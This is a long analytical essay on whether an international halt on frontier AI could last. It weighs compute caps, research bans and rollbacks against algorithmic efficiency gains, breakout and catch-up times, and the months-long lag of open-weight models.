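# How durable a halt on frontier AI would be, given what is already known

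## What a halt would have to hold back

A halt on frontier AI is an enforced stop to building AI systems more capable than those that already exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek build. A pause is a halt intended to be temporary. Public calls for a pause go back to at least 2023. By late 2026, supporters had written draft treaties, and the head of a leading AI company had argued against the idea in print.

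Much of what is needed to build frontier AI would already exist when a halt began. The papers describing how to build today's systems are public, some finished models are free to download, the chips are in data centres, and thousands of people know how to do the work. How long a halt could last depends on which of these a government can take away, and on how much progress someone could still make with the rest.

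### How a frontier model is made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the network some data, compares its output with the desired answer, adjusts the weights very slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of fragments of text. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model, a process called inference, on far less hardware than training required. With enough chips, they can run many copies at once.

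*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs into data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Skilled people supply and combine all three. The algorithms are the design of the network and the procedure for adjusting its weights. Compute is usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it. As a rule of thumb, training a network of the standard design takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text, so a network with 100 billion weights that reads 10 trillion fragments needs roughly 6×10^24 FLOP.

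The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection drawn mostly from the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies that restrict compute or data because it takes large amounts of both. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a model that can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

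Under a law that counted only final training runs, compute could appear to fall even as the total used to develop a model rose. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI used less compute in the final training run of GPT-5 than in that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because the company was getting more out of post-training. But developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, including experiments, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

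Hardware is the easiest input for a government to remove. Sastry and colleagues give four reasons. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. The owner of a physical chip can keep others from using it, inspectors can count computing power, and a handful of firms control key steps in making the chips. The biggest AI data centre that Epoch AI knows of now has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick.

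Copying data, algorithms or trained models costs almost nothing and leaves the first holder with as much as before, so a government that seizes one copy cannot be sure that no others exist. A company can delete weights it has kept private, but nobody can recall weights once they are published. Controls on chips would also not have prevented some of the most important ideas. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, worked with amounts of data and compute similar to what others already had.

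People are easier to hold back than files but harder to hold back than chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier development at thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a government to keep track of. A ban could take most of them off the work, but they would keep their knowledge, and small-scale research could continue unobserved. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that around half were developed with the computing power of fewer than eight H100s, and knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at scale takes more hardware, which makes the work easier to notice.

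### Three kinds of halt

The simplest design is a compute cap, a legal limit on the FLOP that anyone may use to train one model. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's 2023 summary in Astral Codex Ten of a debate among forecasters and activists, gave the example of a ban on models trained with more compute than GPT-4. That would put the limit near 1.6×10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, a model of similar training compute. The largest known training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about thirty times as much. The EU's AI Act already uses a similar threshold, attaching duties to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but those duties fall well short of a ban.

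A compute cap is a single number that inspectors can check against physical equipment, but it is doubtful that a cap amounts to a halt. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how such a treaty might end and assumes that even a cap below the compute in common use would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that stay under it.

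That objection leads to a second design, a cap together with a ban on research that advances general capabilities. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose staff have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would restrict both the scale of training and the study of better methods, while leaving existing models in use. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The research ban closes the gap that Finke describes, but it is considerably harder to verify than limits on chips, because it requires monitoring people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

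A rollback goes further and withdraws models that already exist. The case for it follows from a condition that Scher and colleagues set on their own plan, that the halt begin before anyone has trained a system that could do catastrophic harm merely by running or could automate a substantial part of AI development. After that point, they write, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. There are signs that this point is close or has already passed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) judged that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If he is right, a halt that leaves the best models running would also let them continue doing AI research. But a rollback can withdraw only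 models whose weights have stayed private, so everyone could still start from the best model already published.

### Four ways a halt can fail

A cap on compute can stay in force but restrict developers less and less as their methods improve. Researchers express the value of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a fixed result. A method with a gain of two lets a developer under the cap build what formerly took twice the permitted compute, and successive gains multiply. Scher and colleagues use a historical average of a threefold cut each year. They add that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, so does the size of the smallest cluster that inspectors have to find, until ordinary consumer computers are enough. Estimating how quickly this would happen requires measurements of past algorithmic progress and some idea of how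 much of that progress would continue after the large laboratories stopped looking for better methods.

Another risk is breakout, in which a party to the halt resumes forbidden development, openly or in secret. Scher considers three kinds of violator: a state with a hidden project and excellent security, an established AI company that is generally law-abiding, and academics or small groups who act out of conviction and would probably progress slowly, if at all. In each case, other governments have only the breakout time in which to notice and respond. This is the interval between the start of the violation and the capability that the halt was meant to prevent, and it depends heavily on what hardware is left. Scher and colleagues concede that a country might reach that capability quickly if existing chips were still in place. They estimate that if the chips and their supply chain had been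 dismantled, it might need a decade or more just to build the infrastructure.

Estimates of construction time alone vary a good deal. Finke suggests that a country leaving the treaty should give four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre to date was built in about four months. Epoch AI generally puts the time for a one-gigawatt site at about two years. Four months is suitable as a worst case, and a state in a hurry could presumably build faster than the two years a typical project takes. Construction times are no evidence of whether states would choose to defect or whether their rivals would find out. The record of earlier bans is better evidence on both questions than anything in computing.

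A halt can also fail without anyone breaking a promise, if it leaves some developers out. The catch-up time is how long a follower needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt on its own would gain around six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt that wasn't imposed on other countries would last until the next country caught up, likely in a couple of years. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) treats catch-up time as the defining limit of any pause among leading companies alone, since the pause can last only as long as their joint lead over the nearest company still racing.

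These figures measure only how followers catch up, not whether they could overtake the leaders. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence. A follower that has relied on copying might slow down once it had no one ahead to copy. The size of the gap between leaders and followers, and how much followers depend on the leaders' work, are observable now.

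Finally, a halt could hold for its full term and still fail if capability jumps when it ends. The usual worry is a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused during the halt and developers can apply it all at once afterwards. According to Epoch AI, the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. If factories kept that up through a three-year halt, a single quarter's sales at the end would carry about sixteen times the computing power of a quarter's sales at the start. Finke raises a related problem with fixed expiry dates. Developers who are confident that governments will not renew the agreement can spend the remaining time preparing, so the restrictions may have to cover preparation too. The size of the jump would depend on whether chip production continued and on how much hardware, rather than ideas or data,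 was limiting progress. Estimating it requires models of AI progress more than observation.

These failures worsen one another. Better algorithms shorten the breakout time because a secret project then needs fewer chips. An outsider close to catching up gives the members a reason to leave.

### Positions in late 2026

Much of the public argument at the end of 2026 was about how much time is needed, and therefore how long a halt would have to last.

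Amodei wants to slow AI progress, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". The September essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to that of employees, that companies in democracies coordinate on limits to the rate of progress, and that the United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as possible. In Amodei's view, an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger if used well. Amodei saw little sense in the 2023 talk of a pause because models were then too weak to learn much from, which is no longer the case.

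The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, is blunter about stopping. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Only the first ground bears on whether a halt would hold, and it is the catch-up problem again. It is strongest against a halt by the democracies alone. It would need a further argument, that China would refuse or cheat, to count against an agreement that also bound China. Amodei does not treat China as a reason to do nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports with approval Amodei's answer that there are other ways to slow China down and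 that the American lead leaves room for reasonable precautions, but considers the precautions Anthropic offers woefully inadequate.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland writes that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China could provide. The group would therefore pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If talks failed and China seemed set on racing anyway, the group would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Its preferred deal, described in *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than stop it permanently, while several companies in several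 countries advance slowly and publish their research. Lifland also considers MIRI's agreement an acceptable outcome.

Lifland also estimated the effects of milder measures. In his November essay, Amodei suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to build its successors. In the group's modelling, this would delay the arrival of an AI as good as the best human AI researchers by about two months. Postponing a pretraining run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by two or three days. These are medians from wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the pretraining estimate is somewhat too low. Still, the pretraining result illustrates why halting only one stage of the work may delay progress very little.

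MIRI asks for the longest halt, potentially decades. Scher and colleagues argue that making superintelligence safe is probably a hard technical problem, and nobody can say how hard. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short, so they want governments to build an agreement that can last and shorten it if the safety work goes well. In November 2025 they believed their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but they acknowledged that the political will did not exist. They also accept that the agreement might not last long enough. Countries outside it might continue development, or members might run secret projects. Leaders who suspected a secret project might then weigh that danger against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

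## How fast better algorithms weaken a compute limit

A compute cap limits how many operations a developer may use for training, but not how efficiently the developer uses them. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a fixed result. The result is usually a given loss (the model's average error when predicting text it has not seen) or a given score on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

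Suppose that new methods together bring a gain of r each year. The compute needed for a fixed capability then falls from C₀ today to

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

after t years, and a fall by a factor F takes log F / log r years. MIRI's proposed agreement would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP, about a hundredth of a 10^26 FLOP run, which is now an ordinary size for a frontier model. If r is 3, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under that cap in about 4.2 years. At 1.5x a year it would take about 11 years, and at 10x only two.

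Governments could keep lowering the cap to offset better algorithms, but not indefinitely. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, offsetting a decade of progress would mean cutting the cap from 10^24 FLOP to about 1.7×10^19, which a single H100 can perform in less than a day. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes both this problem and a second one, hidden clusters. Training a frontier model may now take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. At 3x a year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would fit on eight in under nine years, and eight chips are too few for inspectors to find reliably. At 1.5x a year, this would take more than twenty years.

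These calculations hold capability at today's level. But a halt is meant to prevent more capable models, so it also matters how much models trained at the cap would improve. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency has grown threefold a year, then effective compute, the product of the two, has grown fifteenfold. Under a cap on compute, it would still grow threefold. Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so progress would continue at about 40% of its earlier pace.

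Everything therefore depends on r, and on whether r would stay the same once a cap was in force.

### Estimates from past models

The figure of about 3x a year that appears in many policy proposals goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each model's size, publication date, amount of training text and loss on standard text collections. They started from a scaling law, an equation in which the loss falls as the network grows and as it trains on more text:

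L = A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. Ho and colleagues let the effective values of N and D grow by a constant percentage each year, so that a weight or a fragment of text counts for more in 2023 than in 2012. They took the growth rate that best fits the data as the rate of algorithmic progress. After comparing around 90 versions of the equation, they found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

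Compute and algorithms improved together over those years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of the paper, also notes that an innovation's value depends on model size, so the paper's results do not carry over directly to small compute budgets. This makes the number harder to use in designing a cap.

The equation also wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have distorted the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, a lead author of the paper, calls this argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. With updated data, the study's confidence interval runs from 1.5x to 64x a year.

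Loss on old text collections says little about what present models can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. A benchmark stops being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

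where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. If b rises by Δb in a year among frontier models, the annual gain is exp(Δb/k). Their central estimate is about 6x.

Only three families of models had enough data to estimate a rate. The estimate is 5x a year for the original LLaMA family, 4x for LLaMA 2 and 20x for LLaMA 3.1. Allowing for error within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. At 1x, better algorithms would never weaken a cap, and at 50x the hundredfold fall in the example would take about 14 months.

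The same equation implies that capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was about 0.55 units, so developers under a cap would need almost two years for a step that recently took one. Because k is uncertain, the 0.3 could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5. The estimate also assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale of compute, which the researchers had too little data to test.

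The highest estimates come from a simpler method: find the model that reaches a given capability level with the least training compute at each date, then fit a line to the results. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025 and got 16x a year from the median line and 60x from a weighted average. A single release can greatly change such a line. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this implies a gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times, per year.

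Scher's figures also measure catch-up, which is the fall in the compute needed to match a capability level that someone has already reached. A follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, which makes matching the frontier take much less compute but does not get anyone beyond it. Catch-up rates therefore probably overstate the danger that developers working under the cap pose to a halt on more capable systems.

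Other estimates are closer to 3x. Amodei guessed about 4x a year in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists an estimate of 3.22x a year from better algorithms, based on the falling price of running open models. That price concerns inference, which a cap on training does not limit, so the agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. Scher and Ho, who are closest to the data, personally guess higher rates. Scher expects about 20x in catch-up progress over the next year (80% interval 2x to 200x), and Ho guesses 10x a year including post-training (80% interval 2x to 50x).

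### Experiments at a fixed scale

None of these estimates can show what would have happened if compute had stayed constant. Researchers can test this, within limits, by running experiments that change the method but use the same amount of compute.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to break down the 22,000-fold improvement in pretraining efficiency between 2012 and 2023, a figure they derive from Ho and colleagues' work, into the contributions of individual changes. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same loss. They tested components such as the function each artificial neuron applies to its inputs, the way the network keeps track of word order, and the procedure for adjusting the weights. Most changes improved efficiency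 by less than 2x.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separately measured gains gives a 21.7x advantage for a modern Transformer over an LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, but the measured advantage was 7.9x. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for improvements they had not tested, such as better training data. This brought the total to about 76x, still around 290 times smaller than 22,000x.

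Their explanation is that the largest gains depend on how much compute a developer uses. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM is proportional to C^0.28, where C is compute, so it nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9x at a loss that small models can reach and 29x at a lower one. Extrapolating to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical scale of notable models in 2023, gives a gain of 352x for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers.

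The gain from another change also grows with compute. Developers who followed a rule published in 2020 spent too much of their compute on larger networks and too little on more text. The 2022 correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, makes almost no difference around 10^20 FLOP, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that it gives a 3.7x gain at the 2023 scale and a larger one beyond that. With the smaller fixed gains included, the reconstructed total is 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. The two changes whose gains depend on compute account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale.

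The total is very sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. If that difference is up to 25% larger or smaller, the total can be anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even with the curves pinned to a measured result at 10^16 FLOP. The share that depends on scale is more stable, and it affects how to interpret an annual rate of progress. Much of what looks like a steady supply of inventions may be one or two old inventions whose benefit grows with the amount of compute used. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network works on each fragment of text. The efficiency of these models appears to climb every year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at 2x when compared with ordinary Transformers.

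Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, starting with the design of GPT-2 and a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They trained combinations of recipes and texts with up to 10^19 FLOP and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At that budget, six years of better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x, and six years of better models gave 3.7x. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to roughly 44x, or 1.9x a year.

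Patel and Han suspect that the data gains would be smaller in large models, which have enough spare capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also think that 3.7x understates the value of work on models, because that work mainly made very large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. This benefit would matter little under a cap, since nobody could legally carry out the larger runs.

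The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in 2024, offers another measurement. Contestants try to train a network of about 124 million weights to a set loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, all using the same data. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found a total gain of roughly 30x over a baseline modelled on GPT-2. Spread over the seven years since GPT-2 came out, that is 1.6x a year, or about 2.2x with a rough allowance for better data. The annual rate would be much higher if measured over the roughly two years in which contestants made the gains. But some of their tricks probably work only in this contest, and the record-holders could draw on everything the field had learned since 2019.

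The table applies each rate to a hundredfold fall in the compute needed, such as from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP.

| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Years for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level already reached, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 1.1 to 1.7 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmark scores of frontier models | 6x | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining loss, 2012–2023 | 2.7x | 4.7 |
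| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from experiments, with compute growing, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | 6.2 |
| Patel and Han | Models and data at 10^19 FLOP, 2019–2025 | 1.9x | 7.3 |
| Gundlach | One small model on fixed data, 2019–2026 | 1.6x | 9.7 |

### Whether a cap slows its own erosion

The two lowest rates in the table come from tests that held the scale of training fixed, as a cap would. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that if efficiency gains come mainly from methods that depend on scale, limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

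A compute cap could slow algorithmic progress in two ways. It would stop existing inventions from becoming more valuable. For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with training compute, so if nobody may train above 10^24 FLOP, the lead stops growing there. A cap could also make new inventions harder to find, because a method that works well at large scale may look unremarkable in a small test.

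*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research group Forethought, develops both points. It argues that a hard cap would be more effective than MIRI estimated for its agreement, assuming a threefold fall each year, and that the case for banning research alongside the cap is correspondingly weaker. The reverse applies to plans such as *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while holding back better algorithms. Under such plans, the most valuable methods would become steadily easier to notice.

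Barnett, who works at MIRI, takes the opposite view. He gives a range of 3x to 60x a year for past algorithmic progress and concludes that a government wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research.

For pretraining, the evidence favours Forethought. The top of Barnett's range comes from followers catching up during years when the whole industry's compute was growing. At the fixed-scale rates of 1.6x to 1.9x a year, a hundredfold fall in the compute needed for a given capability takes seven to ten years. On a logarithmic scale, effective compute would grow at roughly a fifth of its earlier pace, compared with two-fifths in the simple calculation with r = 3.

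These rates may not hold under a cap. Patel and Han fixed the size of their test runs, but the recipes and texts they tested came from a field whose budgets were rising every year. Some of those methods may have needed large experiments to discover or confirm, and a halt would end such experiments. However, developers who could no longer make progress through larger runs would put their effort into efficiency. Anthropic has raised this concern about limits on pretraining. According to the summary in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and could spend the waiting time looking for better ways to train.

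The claim that a cap hides new inventions is weaker than the claim that it stops old ones from gaining value. Gundlach and colleagues could see the Transformer's advantage in experiments that took three days on eight V100s, a chip two generations older than the H100, so no realistic cap would have hidden it. The Chinchilla correction becomes visible only well above 10^20 FLOP, but a cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave ample room to find it too. Such a cap could completely hide only those inventions that give no benefit below 10^24 FLOP, which would matter to a party that broke the cap but which developers who obeyed it could not use.

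### What the experiments leave out

The scaling experiments used networks of at most 29 million weights. Applying their results to a cap of 10^24 FLOP means extrapolating across six orders of magnitude or more, and Epoch AI had already called a shorter extrapolation from the same line of work heroic. Ho worried in that case that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale. Some evidence also fits the theory poorly. In early 2026, Ho observed that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Rates measured on public models up to 2025 may therefore already be too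 low.

Other findings strengthen the case that gains from better algorithms depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs as a constant 2x gain. Forethought cites two later estimates, 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain keeps growing with compute. If either is right, more of the past decade's progress depended on rising compute budgets than the reconstruction suggests.

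Reinforcement learning is a larger gap in the measurements above, almost all of which concern pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Lorica compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, with much of the difference due to reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional models to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

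In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of capability rose two to three times faster for reasoning models than for earlier ones. Those three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth, a set of machine-learning tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. A compute limit might therefore weaken much faster for some abilities than for others, and mathematics and programming are among the abilities most useful for AI research.

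No one has measured the gain from reinforcement learning at different amounts of compute, so it is not known whether it depends on scale in the way that the Transformer does. Forethought thinks it probably does. A model has to solve some problems by itself before a grader has any successes to reward, and small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. Even if Forethought is right, this would give a compute cap limited protection, because models large enough for reinforcement learning to work well already exist. A developer could start from one and spend all the permitted compute on further training, unless the cap also counted the compute that went into the original model.

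A training cap also leaves developers free to use more compute when running a model. Reasoning models give better answers when they run for longer, and the extra compute doesn't count toward the training total. However, Barnett observes that if dangerous capability required a very large amount of inference, it might be feasible only on big clusters that inspectors already monitored. This check would be weaker if later methods also reduced the compute needed for inference.

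Another weakness of the erosion formula is that it assumes steady progress from year to year. Ho and colleagues estimate that the Transformer alone was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute far more to it, 72% of the logarithmic gain in their reconstruction. If that is right, most years from 2012 to 2023 brought only small refinements, and the average rate for the period describes hardly any single year. One case is not enough to estimate how often such large advances occur, and AI systems that speed up research could make them more frequent.

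At the training budgets of 2017, the Transformer needed about 77 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same performance. Another invention with the same gain would cut the training compute for a model that now takes 10^26 FLOP to 1.3×10^24, almost within a 10^24 FLOP cap, with no change in hardware. Counting chips would give governments no warning, and if the inventors published the method, every developer working under the cap could use it.

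## What papers, open weights and trained staff already make possible

Published papers, downloadable models and experienced staff are already enough for a developer under a compute cap to build systems a few months behind the best.

### Public methods and secret ones

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) is one of the most complete public accounts of how to build a large model. A university institute in Abu Dhabi published it in November along with six models. The largest has 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text). The team released the finished weights, 380 checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. It also released the software that produced the data, which developers of open models rarely disclose.

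Anyone can follow the recipe from beginning to end. The team trained the largest model to predict text on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on another 1.9 trillion chosen more carefully, with longer documents and records of AI systems carrying out tasks. It then used reinforcement learning to train five versions, each on one type of work, such as search or scientific reasoning. It merged them by combining their weights, which takes a few minutes, and corrected the remaining weaknesses with worked examples. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

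The text-prediction stages needed about 2.4×10^24 FLOP, by the rule of six operations per weight per token. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could do this in about ten weeks. The total is more than twice the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, so anyone repeating the run during such a halt would have to hide a cluster of roughly that size. But a smaller model in the same release, which uses fewer than 5 billion weights at a time, needed only about 6×10^23 FLOP for pretraining. The draft would allow a run of that size with approval and monitoring. Whoever repeated it could also download about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text instead of generating them.

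The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second among five open models on most tests of programming and multi-step tasks. One of the others is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. So K2-Horizon's fully public recipe produces a model roughly a year behind the closed frontier, and probably further behind in expert-level science, its main weakness.

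Companies nearer the frontier publish less, but still a good deal. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the design of a model with 1.6 trillion weights, the measures that kept its training stable and the software that ran it. With a million tokens of input, the new design needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor. Companies usually don't disclose their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

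The leading American companies keep their weights private and often do not even disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's database lists the training compute of most of their recent models as unknown and marks its figure for GPT-5 as speculative.

It is uncertain how long such secrets last, but the known cases suggest months. Ho, in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), cites AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a similar system within seven months, scoring 80% on a standard measure against 90% for the original. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several competitors followed within months. Ho has heard, but only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after the announcement.

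However, these imitators were free to experiment. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so learning that a method works evidently doesn't eliminate most of the experimentation needed to make it work. A halt that restricted experiments would probably make the remaining secrets last longer than they do now.

### How far behind the open models are

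The strongest open model at the end of 2026 is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot AI. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that it has 3 trillion weights. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures its lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

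Epoch AI's latest overall estimate (2026) is that the best open model trails the best closed model by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When they required the open model's estimated score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. Epoch had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

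Epoch AI gives two reasons why four months may understate the lag. Companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, plausibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. The second effect seems large. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. DeepSeek's own comparison suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro trails the frontier in reasoning by three to six months, while CAISI (2026) put the model's overall lag at about eight. The general lag is probably closer to six to eight months than to the two or three that Kimi K3.1 Pro's public scores imply.

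The lag also varies by ability, and cyberattack is the best studied of the dangerous ones. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), found open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten in its earlier evaluations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was further behind in tests by the British and American institutes than its general scores suggested. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in a web browser's software. The best American models gained full control on 20 of them on average, and Kimi K3 on none. Yet in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

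A rollback of every closed model would therefore take everyone back only to the frontier of about half a year ago.

### Running, adapting and surpassing a published model

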